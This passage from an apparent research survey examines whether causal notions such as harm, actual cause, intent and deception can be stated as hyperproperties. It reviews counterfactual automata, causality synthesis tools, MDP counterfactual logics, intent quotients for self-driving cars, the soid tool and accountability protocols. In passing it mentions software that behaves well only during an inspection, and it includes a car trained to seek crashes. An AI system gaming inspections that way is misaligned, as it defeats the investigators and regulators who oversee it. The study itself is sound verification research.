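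A contingency gives the expected answer here, as it did for Batman and the cannonball. In the actual trace, the arbiter did not grant access at the third step. If we hold this fixed and remove the first request, the program never gets access, so the first request was a cause. But in the resulting run the arbiter ignores the program's only request, which the real arbiter never does. Coenen and colleagues therefore check the hyperproperty on a larger system, the counterfactual automaton, which includes such runs.

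### Two meanings of "system"

Coenen (2019) states in *Causality and Hyperproperties* that "causality itself is a hyperproperty". On this account, c causes e if one trace contains both c and e and a similar trace contains neither. This seems to contradict the argument's conclusion because "system" has a different meaning in each.

Coenen's account works for an open system, which leaves its inputs to the environment and has traces for every input the environment might supply. The argument is about a closed system, which includes whatever chooses those inputs. If the assistant is part of the system and always recommends the headphones, there is no trace without a recommendation. By Coenen's test, the recommendation then did not cause the purchase, even when the user is persuadable.

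Both claims are therefore correct for the kind of system they describe. Removing the assistant and treating its recommendation as an input turns the closed system into an open one. But the closed system's traces do not determine the open system's traces, because the persuadable and determined users have the same trace before this change and different ones after it. Someone who has only the closed system's traces also needs to know how the user would respond to other recommendations.

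The result can also depend on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. Tschantz and colleagues consider a case in which Google passes an advertiser information about a visitor, the advertiser changes what it sends to Google, and the visitor sees a different ad. If the system is Google alone, the advertiser's messages are low inputs, which the definition of noninterference holds fixed, so Google can satisfy it. If the system also includes the advertiser, it violates noninterference.

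Some researchers define causal notions directly on a program's traces. *Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation* (2019) analyses responsibility using the set of all complete runs of a program, including infinite ones. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses counterfactuals to specify when a system's behaviour is explainable to the people or programs that interact with it. In its logic, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds on a trace if B is true in the most similar traces where A is true. The modeller supplies the similarity measure, which can differ between agents and represents each agent's causal model.

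A similarity measure adds causal information to the trace set, but it can only rank traces that the system has. If a condition A is true in no trace, every statement about what would have happened under A counts as true. Suppose the assistant always recommends the headphones. Then it is true in this logic both that the user would have bought them without a recommendation and that the user would not have. Both statements are true whether the user is persuadable or already determined to buy.

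The restriction also affects one of Finkbeiner and Siber's own examples, in which an applicant gets a job offer if their field and gender match a recruiter's preferences. In one version, the recruiter wants an accountant, but the applicant can only work in sales or IT. Under the rule for offers, an applicant of the preferred gender would have got the job if they had been an accountant. But the system has no trace in which the applicant is an accountant, so this does not count as an explanation in the logic.

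That result makes sense if the purpose is to give applicants explanations they can act on, which is one of the uses Finkbeiner and Siber have in mind. It would be the wrong result for a tribunal that had to decide whether the missing qualification caused the applicant's rejection.

### What each definition needs

The table lists what each definition requires beyond the traces of the closed system. "Other inputs or choices" means changing the suspected cause or the agent's decision. "Changed equations" means replacing the equation of some other variable. "Same noise" means that the actual and hypothetical cases must share their noise.

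| Definition | Other inputs or choices | Changed equations | Same noise | Policy oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | yes | no | no | no |
| Harm relative to a default action | yes | no | yes | no |
| Actual cause with a contingency | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Instrumental control incentive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Intent, from beliefs and utility | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Behavioural intent | no | yes | yes | yes |
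| Deception | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Noninterference needs the least, because it compares distributions of outputs under different inputs. Harm can also be a hyperproperty if the action is an input and the traces record all the relevant noise. The definitions below harm in the table also change other equations. A contingency holds another variable at its actual value, the test for an instrumental control incentive gives one variable the value it would have had under a different decision, and both definitions of intent involve guaranteeing an outcome.

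Identifying deception requires a policy oracle because of how the definition of deception treats belief. In the war game described earlier, the opponent never sees whether the signaller is strong, so its policy has no rule for responding to that information. To establish what the opponent believes, we need to know which policy it would adopt if it could see the signaller's strength.

Even when we know every equation in the environment and the agent's policy, identifying behavioural intent requires a policy oracle, which tells us how the agent would change its policy if the environment changed. Suppose two assistants each serve a persuadable user and always recommend the headphones. If R is the recommendation and B is the purchase, the equations are R = 1 and B = R in both cases, so the two causal models are identical and give the same result for every counterfactual. If we guaranteed the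 purchase by replacing B = R with B = 1, one assistant would stop recommending the headphones, because it recommended them only to get the sale. The other would continue out of habit, so only the first behaviourally intends the purchase.

The causal model cannot show this difference because an intervention on B leaves the equation for R unchanged, so the assistant keeps recommending the headphones in both models. The policy oracle adds the missing information by specifying how each assistant would change its policy if the purchase were guaranteed. Researchers likewise had to move the coin to tell the two CoinRun agents apart.

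Assumptions about the agent can sometimes replace the oracle. If the agent meets the two conditions under which Ward and colleagues' definitions of intent agree, knowing its utility function is enough to work out what it intends. But the equations for R and B do not contain the utility function either.

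## Turning interventions into runs of a larger system

The argument against hyperproperties takes a system and its traces as fixed. A defender of hyperproperties can reply that the modeller described too small a system. If a definition depends on what would happen under an intervention, the modeller can build a larger system that also includes runs with the intervention, and state the definition as a hyperproperty of that system.

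Clarkson and Schneider provide most of what this reply needs in a passage headed "Beyond Hyperproperties?", where they ask whether hyperproperties leave out any security policy. Every policy on trace sets is a hyperproperty by definition, so an exception would need a different notion of system or policy. They show that state machines, probabilistic systems and several other models can all be encoded as sets of traces, because a state can hold extra information. For example, a state can record which transition led to it, which preserves the branching that a plain list of outputs would lose. They do not know whether any kind of system lacks such an encoding.

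In *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) point out that the equations of a causal model of the kind Halpern and Pearl use can also be encoded in a machine that runs for a single step.

### Pairing a system with an altered copy

Some policies concern several systems at once. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of diversity, which requires a group of systems to do the same job with different implementations. They turn this into a policy on one system by forming a product of the systems, whose traces are sequences of tuples containing one state from each system.

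The same construction works for interventions. We can pair the assistant that always recommends the headphones to its only user with a copy in which R = 0. If the user is persuadable, the product system has one trace, in which the user buys in the original but not in the copy. If the user is determined, its one trace has the user buying in both. "The recommendation made a difference" is now a trace property, because a checker can examine each paired run on its own.

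The product pairs every run of the original with every run of the copy, so with many users it may pair a determined user with an uninterested one. A counterfactual has to keep the noise the same, so the modeller must record the kind of user in the state and consider only the pairs where it matches. In the original population, among matching pairs where the original has a recommendation and a purchase, 60 percent have no purchase in the copy, the same figure that Pearl's three steps give.

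A product can even express behavioural intent if the modeller pairs an assistant with a copy in which the purchase is guaranteed and the assistant has adapted to that guarantee. But the modeller still needs the policy oracle to build the adapted copy.

### The counterfactual automaton

Coenen and colleagues check for actual causes with a more elaborate construction, the counterfactual automaton. They start with a finite-state machine and one actual run, which must eventually repeat in a loop so that it has a finite description. They then build the larger system in two steps.

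1. **Copy the machine.** There is one copy for each step in the description of the actual run. A run of the automaton moves to the next copy at every step, and from the last copy it goes back to the start of the loop. The current copy therefore shows which step of the actual run to compare with.
2. **Add reset switches.** Each output gets an extra input. While this switch is off, the machine follows its usual rules. Turning it on gives the output the value it has at the next step of the actual run, and the machine continues from a state with that value.

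Their small example works like a light with a button. Pressing the button while the light is off turns the light on for one step, and presses while the light is on have no effect. In the actual run, someone presses the button at every step from the second onward. The description of this run has three steps, an opening step and a loop of two, so the automaton has three copies of the machine.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
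|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button in the actual run | – | press | press | press | press | press |
| Light in the actual run | off | off | on | off | on | off |
| Button without the even-numbered presses | – | – | press | – | press | – |
| Light without those presses | off | off | off | on | off | on |
| Light without those presses, reset at even steps | off | off | off | off | off | off |

In the actual run, only the button presses at even steps affected the light. But if we remove them, the presses at odd steps still turn the light on, so the even-step presses fail the but-for test. The last row adds a contingency by resetting the light to its actual values at steps 4 and 6, when it was off, and the light then stays off throughout. The cause of the light coming on is therefore that someone pressed the button at an even step.

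The original machine cannot produce the run in the last row, because in that run someone presses the button while the light is off and the light does not come on. The automaton also has a run in which the light comes on at every odd step from the third onward, even though nobody presses the button.

Coenen and colleagues test a proposed cause by checking one formula on the automaton. They write it in HyperQPTL, an extension of HyperLTL that can also distinguish odd steps from even ones. The formula covers the runs that lack the cause but otherwise change the actual inputs as little as possible. For each of these, there must be a run with the same inputs, and possibly some resets, that lacks the effect. The cause and effect must also be present in the actual run, and no narrower cause may pass the same test.

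They prove in Theorem 11 that this problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches a correct yes-or-no answer. The theorem covers causes and effects that are *ω-regular*, meaning that an automaton with finitely many states can recognize them in infinite runs. Most requirements engineers write for such machines are ω-regular.

The answer can depend on how much the outputs reveal about the state. If several states have the same outputs, a reset can lead to any of them, and the analysis becomes less precise. Coenen and colleagues suggest adding outputs that identify the state, again using Clarkson and Schneider's point that states can hold extra information.

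### Finding the cause of a leak

*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* introduced an earlier version of the automaton for a different problem. When a system violates a hyperproperty, a checking program returns several runs that together violate it, and engineers have to compare the runs to work out what went wrong.

In the paper's example, a system's public outputs must not depend on its secret inputs. The program returns two runs, one with no secret inputs and one with secret inputs at the first two steps. Their public outputs differ at the second step. If we remove only the first secret input, the runs agree at the second step, but the second secret input now changes the public output at the third step, which it did not do in the actual run. Resetting that output to its actual value makes the two runs agree everywhere, so the first secret input alone caused the leak. Again, the original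 system cannot produce the run with the reset.

Coenen and colleagues show that a model checker can search for such causes in a product of the original system and one counterfactual automaton for each returned run. The formula switches between "for every run" and "there is a run" once more than the original requirement. Each additional switch can exponentially increase the computation needed for checking, which suggests that finding the cause of a violation is harder than finding the violation.

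### Counterfactual statements about one run

Engineers may also want to write counterfactual statements directly. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, define a logic for this in which each such statement is true or false of a single run. Their example is an elevator that moves back and forth between the bottom and middle of three floors. The statement "if the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true of this run. The statement that it would have been there two steps after the start is false, because the double move could have come later, but the statement that it *might* have been there by then is true.

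An algorithm can decide any statement in this logic once the modeller has supplied a *universe*, which is the set of runs to consider, and a similarity relation, which ranks those runs by how close they are to the actual one. The universe may include runs that the system does not have, whereas the logic in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* could rank only the system's own runs.

Finkbeiner and Siber use this freedom to reproduce Halpern's definition of an actual cause. In a standard example, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes or someone drops a match. Someone dropped a match, there was no lightning, and the forest burned. The universe gives each variable one switch for interventions and another for contingencies. For the fire, the condition is

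fire ↔ (((lightning or match) and not i) or c).

Turning on i prevents the fire, and turning on c restores the fire's actual value. "Lightning or match" is the structural equation for the fire, so the modeller has copied the causal model into the description of the universe. Finkbeiner and Siber acknowledge that building the universe from what happened in the actual case may seem problematic. They reply that modellers also have to alter structural equations to represent interventions and contingencies.

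### Computing causes automatically

The algorithms so far check a cause that someone has proposed. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that computes the cause of any ω-regular effect. It first had to handle cases where no run without the cause is closest to the actual run. Suppose a client requests access at every step, and we ask what would have happened if it had eventually stopped. The later it stops, the closer the run is to the actual one, so no run is closest. Earlier work added conditions to the similarity relation to guarantee a closest run. The paper's definition of causality instead requires that for every run without the cause, there is a run at least as close that lacks both the cause and the effect.

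This leads to a simple description of the cause. A sequence of inputs ρ belongs to the cause exactly when

every run of the system that is at least as close to the actual run as ρ has the effect.

For example, suppose a machine eventually outputs e if input x ever arrives, or if input y arrives at the first step. In the actual run, x arrives at every step and y never does. The cause of e is that x arrived at some point. "x arrived at every step" is too narrow, because missing one x would not have prevented e. "x arrived at some point, or y arrived at the first step" is too broad, because a run with no inputs, which does not produce e, is closer to the actual run than a run with y and no x.

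Finkbeiner and colleagues built CORP, a tool that computes such causes. It also checks a proposed cause by computing the correct one and comparing the two. On one benchmark, this check took 0.11 seconds, compared with 22.84 seconds for an earlier tool that encodes the question as a hyperproperty. They also ran CORP on circuits that a neural network had designed incorrectly. It traced one error to four input values in the first three steps, and changing any one of them would have avoided the violation.

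Users of CORP can turn contingencies on or off. The tool uses the counterfactual automaton when they are on and only the system's own runs otherwise. In the light example, the cause is a press at an even step with contingencies and a press at any step without them.

The automaton that describes a cause can be very large. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, study its size for different kinds of effect. They treat one run as closer to the actual run than another if its changed inputs are a subset of the other's. In the table, m is the size of the automaton for the effect, n is the number of states in the system, and p is the length of the actual run's description.

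| Kind of effect | Example | Is the cause always of the same kind? | Minimum growth with n in the worst case | Upper bound on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | the client never gets access | yes | 2ⁿ | p · 2^(n · 2^O(m)) |
| Guarantee | the client gets access at some point | yes | 2ⁿ | p · 2^(n · 2^O(m)) |
| Recurrence | the client gets access infinitely often | yes | 3ⁿ | p · 3^(n · 2^O(m log m)) |
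| Persistence | the client eventually has access forever | no | 2^Ω(n log n) | p · 2^(n log n · 2^O(m log m)) |
| Any ω-regular effect | any combination of these | yes | 2^Ω(n log n) | p · 2^(n log n · 2^O(m log m)) |

Here O marks an upper limit on growth and Ω a lower one, ignoring constant factors. For every kind of effect, the size can also grow doubly exponentially with m. The proof uses an effect whose automaton has about m states, but whose cause is that the input contains all 2^m strings of m zeros and ones. An automaton that reads the input has to keep track of which strings have already appeared, and there are 2^(2^m) possible sets of them. No algorithm can avoid this growth, because the answer itself is that large.

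The third column has a practical consequence for guarantees, which are properties that a finite part of a run is enough to establish. If a harmful event shows up after finitely many steps, Carelli and colleagues' result implies that its cause does too, so an investigator does not have to wait for the rest of an infinite run. A persistence effect, however, can have a cause that is not a persistence property. Suppose an input is on at every step, and the effect is "the input is always on, or it comes back on at some point after being off". The cause of this persistence effect is that the input is on infinitely often.

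### Reasons that need no impossible runs

A definition can avoid impossible runs by addressing a weaker question. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) study *sufficient reasons*, which researchers already use to explain neural network outputs. A set of input events from the actual run is a sufficient reason for an effect if every run of the system that agrees with the actual run on those events also has the effect. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

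In one of their examples, a faulty controller never gives user 2 access once user 1 has made a request. Both users request access at every step. User 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access, and user 1's later requests do not matter.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also enlarge the system, but they do so to let a formula refer to sets of events. They add one state and a marker, and each extra trace lists one such set and does not represent something the system might do. Given an actual run and an effect, the original system's traces already determine which sets of events are sufficient reasons.

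Checking a sufficient reason is PSPACE-complete, as is checking an ordinary temporal formula. Checking a minimal reason is at least as hard, and finding one takes at most triply exponential time in the length of the effect's formula. Some effects have no minimal set of events. If a client gets access infinitely often because it makes infinitely many requests, any one request can be dropped from the reason, and then another, without end. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also define reasons as temporal properties, such as "the client makes infinitely many requests". There is always exactly one minimal reason of this kind, and an algorithm can compute it in exponential time.

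These definitions cannot always identify which event had an effect in the actual run. In the light example, pressing the button at step 3 is a minimal sufficient reason for the light to come on at some point, because the press turns the light on unless it is already on. Yet that press had no effect in the actual run. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe accept this kind of result. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Each throw is a minimal sufficient reason for the bottle to break, although only Suzy's broke it. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe recommend using actual causes to assign blame and sufficient reasons to find out what would be enough to produce the same outcome.

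### A matter of substance or of bookkeeping

The counterfactual automaton can identify the press that worked because its extra runs contain information that the original traces lack. Suppose that pressing a button turns on two lamps, which otherwise stay off. In machine A, a siren then sounds if the lamps match, but not otherwise. In machine B, the siren sounds whether or not they match. Assume that the outputs always reveal the machine's state. The lamps match in every run, so the siren always sounds and the two machines have the same traces, even though the button is a free input and there is no noise.

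Suppose somebody presses the button. If we remove the press but reset one lamp to "on", the lamps no longer match. In that case the siren stays silent in machine A and sounds in machine B, so the press is an actual cause of the siren in A but not in B. The two machines therefore have different counterfactual automata, and to build the right one we have to know what the machine would do in a state it never enters.

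One can still argue that the dispute is only about notation. Structural equations also require the modeller to supply information that the traces lack, and writing that information as extra runs instead changes no verdict. Finkbeiner and Siber's reconstruction of Halpern's definition shows that the two forms can agree exactly. The papers on the counterfactual automaton also assume that engineers have the machine itself, such as a circuit design, and so can determine what it does in any state. Writing the information as runs then has a clear advantage, because existing model checkers can use it.

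The dispute is arguably substantive because some people have only the traces. A regulator with complete logs of machines A and B could not tell them apart, and learning that causation is a hyperproperty of a system the regulator cannot construct would not help. The reply also proves too much if it allows any enlargement of the system. A designer could label certain states "harmful", which would make harmlessness a trace property that software could check one run at a time, but all the difficulty would lie in deciding which states to label. Calling a definition a hyperproperty of some larger system is therefore informative only if there is also a rule for building that system and a reason to trust the result.

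The reply shows that hyperproperties can express the causal definitions, but it does so by adding runs to the system, so it does not refute the claim that the original traces are insufficient. Calling the definitions hyperproperties is a choice of terminology. The substantive question is which runs to add, since people who agree about every original trace can still disagree about that. An engineer could settle the question for the two machines by forcing one lamp on and listening for the siren, but nobody can go back and withhold the recommendation from the shopper who has already bought the headphones.

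## Checking the definitions when a causal model is given

An investigator who has the causal model can calculate what would have happened without the recommendation by changing an equation in the model. The but-for test needs only one such calculation if the noise is known. Contingencies make the work much harder, because each extra variable doubles the number of sets of variables that the investigator could hold fixed, and 30 variables give about a billion sets.

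### How hard it is to decide actual causation

Deciding whether one variable's value was an actual cause is NP-complete under the definition given earlier, in which a contingency keeps other variables at their actual values. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which consists of a contingency and a new value for the suspected cause, but no known method always finds a solution quickly.

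If the suspected cause includes several variables, the investigator must also show that no smaller part of it would pass the test, which requires ruling out every contingency for every part. The problem is then D₁ᴾ-complete, which roughly means that it combines finding one solution with proving that another kind of solution does not exist. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) gives both complexity results and checks causes in models with two-valued variables using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

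Halpern and Pearl's two earlier definitions also allow contingencies that set variables to values they did not actually have. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, worked out how hard the second definition is to check.

| Version of the definition | Cause with one variable | Cause of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete with two-valued variables, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | the same, since one variable is always enough |
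| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (used here) | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Problems marked Σ₂ᴾ are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed solution can require a long search. In the updated definition, for example, a contingency must pass a further test for every subset of the variables involved. Problems marked D₂ᴾ also require showing that no smaller cause exists. All these results describe the worst case, and many models are much easier to check.

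### Replaying a run with a different policy

Many AI systems act repeatedly in an uncertain environment. Engineers often model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced PCFTL, a temporal logic for counterfactual statements about such systems. Its main operator is

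I@t.P≥p(φ),

which means that if change I had been made t steps ago, requirement φ would have held with probability at least p. For example, I might be a switch to a more cautious policy, and φ might be "the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything".

The calculation follows Pearl's three steps:

1. **Infer the noise.** Each state depends on the previous state, the action and some noise. The program draws random noise and keeps only the draws that reproduce the observed run.
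2. **Change the policy** from the chosen step onward.
3. **Recompute the run** with the inferred noise. If φ covers a period after the observed run ends, the program uses fresh noise for that period.

When t = 0 there is nothing to infer, and the operator gives the effect of switching policies now. Kazemi and Paoletti point out that existing probabilistic hyperproperties can express these forward-looking statements, because they can compare policies, but cannot express counterfactual ones.

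The program estimates the probability by sampling, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. For a threshold of 0.9, Kazemi and Paoletti compared how likely the samples would be if the true probability were 0.88 and if it were 0.92. The ratio of the two likelihoods starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.88/0.92, and each failure by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. The program rejects the claim if the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.21. It would therefore reject the claim if the first seven samples were all failures, and accept it if the first 36 were all successes.

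In one experiment, Kazemi and Paoletti gave a robot on a 4 × 4 grid ten steps to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe area. One move in ten was random, and they deliberately gave the robot a poor policy. They then replayed observed runs with the optimal policy, which would have succeeded more often. The advantage was smaller if the optimal policy took over one step later.

They then tried four tasks on 6 × 6 grids, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The actual policy had trained for 10 million steps and the alternative for 200. In every task, the program accepted the claim that the actual policy had at least a 90 percent chance of success and rejected the same claim about the alternative. Each verdict took at most 125 samples. But these were easy comparisons, and the number of samples grows as the true probability approaches the threshold. The settings also allowed a 20 percent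 chance of wrongly accepting a claim, which would be high for a safety check.

### Measuring how close an agent came to causing an event

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a Markov decision process to look for evidence of intent. For each state s in a run, a model checker calculates three probabilities of reaching the event in question, such as a collision. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to reach it, P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_π is the probability under the agent's own policy. Two measures follow:

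scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency is how much difference the agent's choices could make. The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the event about, and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian, with these invented probabilities of a collision:

| | P_min | P_π | P_max | Scope of agency | Quotient |
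|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with time to brake | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Late, with little time left | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The quotient for the whole run is an average weighted by the scope of agency: (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. The early state counts for more because the car had more influence then over whether it collided. The scope of agency for the run is the unweighted average of the two states' scopes, 0.3.

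Cano Córdoba and colleagues studied a case in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. Their model has about 120,000 states. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope of agency was at least 0.5. The collision had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so it did not support a verdict.

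The program then generated similar collisions by varying the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. With 21 runs, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope was 0.50, which was enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The analysis took about five minutes. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.53 after 100 runs and got no verdict. A third had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 runs, which is evidence that it was not trying to hit the pedestrian.

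The extra runs take place on different roads with different pedestrians, so the verdict reflects how the car tends to drive more than what happened in the original collision. A high quotient also does not show whether an outcome was a goal or a side effect. When Bob burned down his garage for the insurance, he made the destruction of Alice's car as likely as he could, so his quotient for destroying it would be 1. But under Ward and colleagues' definition, he did not intend to destroy it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find evidence of intent, partly because their method does not account for the agent's beliefs.

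The quotient does have a practical advantage over PCFTL. All three probabilities describe what a policy does on average, so the investigator doesn't need to know how the noise in the actual run would have affected a different run.

### Questioning a program about its decisions

Both methods so far need a model of the environment. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, do without one by analysing only the program that made the decision. Their tool, soid, works as follows:

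1. The investigator picks a moment from the program's logs, which record every input at that moment.
2. The investigator changes some inputs, either to new values or to a range of values.
3. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of those inputs and records the conditions under which it takes each path. This technique is known as symbolic execution.
4. An SMT solver, which can reason about numbers as well as logic, checks whether the program *would* always make a certain decision under those inputs, or whether it *might*.

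If the answer to a "would" question is no, or the answer to a "might" question is yes, the solver also returns a concrete example, which the investigator can use to choose the next question.

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered an intersection because another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The researchers had trained three versions of the self-driving car. The standard version was rewarded for speed and heavily penalized for crashing, the impatient one was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological one was rewarded mainly for crashing. All three entered the intersection, so nobody could tell them apart from the crash log.

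| Might the car have stayed where it was? | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other car's signal had been different | yes | no | no |
| If its position could also have been different | yes | no | yes |

Together, the two answers distinguish the three cars. The answers for the pathological car fit a driver who waits for a chance to crash, but the investigator has to supply that interpretation. Answering the first question took about 8 seconds, and answering the second took between 2 and 5 minutes because a range of positions gave the program 19 possible paths instead of 3.

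Analysing the whole program can also reveal errors outside the machine-learned part. In a second test, a decision tree classified patients' health risks using their body mass index. The surrounding code was written for metric units but received pounds and inches, so the index was about 1/700 of its correct value and the program classified a high-risk patient as low-risk. The tree was correct, so examining it alone would not have revealed the error.

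### What a monitor can learn from one run

A runtime monitor is a program that observes one run of a system as it happens. It can check trace properties, such as AgentLTL's rules for tool calls, but it cannot establish noninterference or causation from that run alone.

A monitor with a causal model can calculate counterfactuals for the run it is watching. Kazemi and Paoletti give a formula for a "regret monitor", which checks whether another policy, adopted t steps ago, would have been safe enough when the actual policy was not.

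A monitor that knows all the rules may still be unable to assign blame correctly if it sees only some of the messages. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) describes a sender who must give the same value to a judge and to a go-between, who passes it on to the judge. If the judge receives two different values, either the sender sent different values or the go-between changed one. The judge sees the same thing in both cases, so no rule the judge uses to assign blame can always be right.

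The remedy is to change the protocol so that cheating leaves evidence. If the sender must sign the value and the go-between must forward the signature, the judge can safely blame the sender whenever two correctly signed values differ.

### Reducing accountability to conditions on traces

Künnemann and colleagues call a protocol accountable if its rule for assigning blame always names exactly the parties who caused a violation. A group of parties caused it if:

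1. the violation happened and every party in the group broke the protocol;
2. the violation could still have happened if everyone outside the group had been honest;
3. no smaller group meets the first two conditions.

This definition is counterfactual, yet Künnemann and colleagues reduce it to a list of conditions that a tool can check on ordinary traces. In a simple example, a hospital's computer carries out any request for patient records that a doctor has signed, and logs it. The rule blames the doctor if the log contains a signed request for another doctor's patient, and otherwise blames nobody. The main conditions are:

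- In some run, a dishonest doctor obtains such a record.
- In no run does anyone obtain such a record while the doctor is honest.
- The log contains such a request only if the doctor is dishonest.
- If the log contains no such request, nobody obtained such a record.

Künnemann and colleagues prove that their full list of conditions is equivalent to accountability. They say this contradicts Datta and colleagues' view that accountability is not a trace property. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, however, the first condition is not a trace property, because deleting the run with the dishonest doctor would violate it. The whole list is therefore a hyperproperty, though an unusually simple one, since a tool can check each condition one run at a time.

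The reduction works because the protocol's model already includes the runs needed for comparison. An adversary may take over any party that the model doesn't treat as trusted, so whether each party is honest is effectively an input. The closed system in which the assistant always recommends headphones doesn't include the runs needed for comparison.

The rule also uses a weaker counterfactual than the definition of harm. Its second condition requires only that the violation occur in *some* run where the group acts alone, and that run need not have the same noise as the actual one. This can produce the wrong verdict when parties collude. Suppose a doctor and the chief of medicine jointly sign a forbidden request, but the doctor could have sent it alone by another route. Then the same violation occurs in some run where only the doctor cheats, so the rule would have to blame the doctor alone.

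To prevent this, Künnemann and colleagues compare only runs in which the trusted computer takes the same path through its program. The tool cannot compare two runs directly, so they join the runs end to end and check the result as a single run. This resembles taking the product of a system with its altered copy.

Each of their case studies needed between 7 and 31 conditions. Checking a model of Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, took 41 seconds. The slowest case, a protocol for proving that an authority such as a tax office has applied its rules correctly, took over an hour and a half. The tool found two attacks on the researchers' first design for the hospital system with joint signatures. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (2020) extends the approach to protocols with any number of participants.

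### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a verdict is only as good as the model behind it. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier example of Suzy and Billy's rocks. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes under the original and updated definitions. If it also has variables for whose rock hits, only Suzy's throw counts, even though the calculation is correct in both cases.

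Kazemi and Paoletti checked their method by replaying many observed runs under a new policy and found that the average result agreed with direct simulations of that policy. This is a useful test of the software, but any model with the right transition probabilities would pass it, even if its results for individual runs were different. Those individual results depend on the Gumbel-Max assumption about the noise.

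Cano Córdoba and colleagues set their thresholds below certainty to allow for an agent's imperfect knowledge, and they examine many scenarios instead of one. But every scenario comes from the same model, so if the model is wrong about how well a car brakes on ice, the extra runs will repeat the error. They acknowledge that the method needs a correct model of everything relevant and hope realistic simulators will provide one. Before analysing a neural network, they would also have to translate it into a policy in the model.

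Künnemann and colleagues reduce the risk by assuming little about dishonest parties, who may send any message they can construct. The model still has to specify whom to trust. In one system they studied, a website shows visitors a recent signed statement that its certificate is still valid. The system was accountable if the service that signs these statements was honest. When they dropped that assumption, the tool found an attack in which the service signed a statement that a revoked certificate was still valid.

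Judson and colleagues' tool, soid, has no environment model, so errors in such a model cannot affect its results. Without one, soid can establish what the car would have decided, but not whether a different decision would have prevented the crash, so it cannot measure harm. It also requires a deterministic program, accurate logs and the same code that was running in the car. The last requirement matters because a manufacturer could give investigators a different version, or install software that behaves well only during an inspection.

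## What data and experiments leave undetermined

Investigators rarely have a causal model they can trust, so they must work from data. Even unlimited logs and experiments would usually leave counterfactual questions unanswered.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues ask when the facts at one of Pearl's levels determine the facts at a higher one. Let M be the true model. Counterfactuals *collapse* to interventions if every model that matches M on all interventions also matches M on all counterfactuals. If so, researchers could answer any counterfactual question by running enough experiments, building any model that fits the results, and computing the answer from it. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every M, no level collapses to a lower one.

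"Almost every" here means that a causal model picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution over models, has zero chance of having a collapse. There are exceptions, such as a model in which a fair coin sets X and Y always copies X. Experiments show that Y takes whatever value X has, so Y has no noise of its own that varies from case to case, and every counterfactual has a definite answer.

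Two causal models can match the same logs and experiments but disagree about whether a treatment caused a patient's death. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a patient gets the treatment, and a second, unobserved fair coin, U, affects whether the patient recovers or dies. In model A, patients recover if U = 1, with or without treatment. In model B, treated patients recover if U = 1 and untreated patients recover if U = 0. In both models, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover, so no log or experiment can distinguish the models. Now suppose a patient took the treatment and died, which means that U = 0. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in model A but would have recovered in model B.

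The general proof makes a similar change to almost any model. It takes two values of the noise for which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps the two responses with a small probability. Every experiment still gives the same results, but some combinations of responses become more or less common. An investigator must add assumptions about the mechanism to get a single answer from the data instead of a range.

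### How many patients a treatment kills

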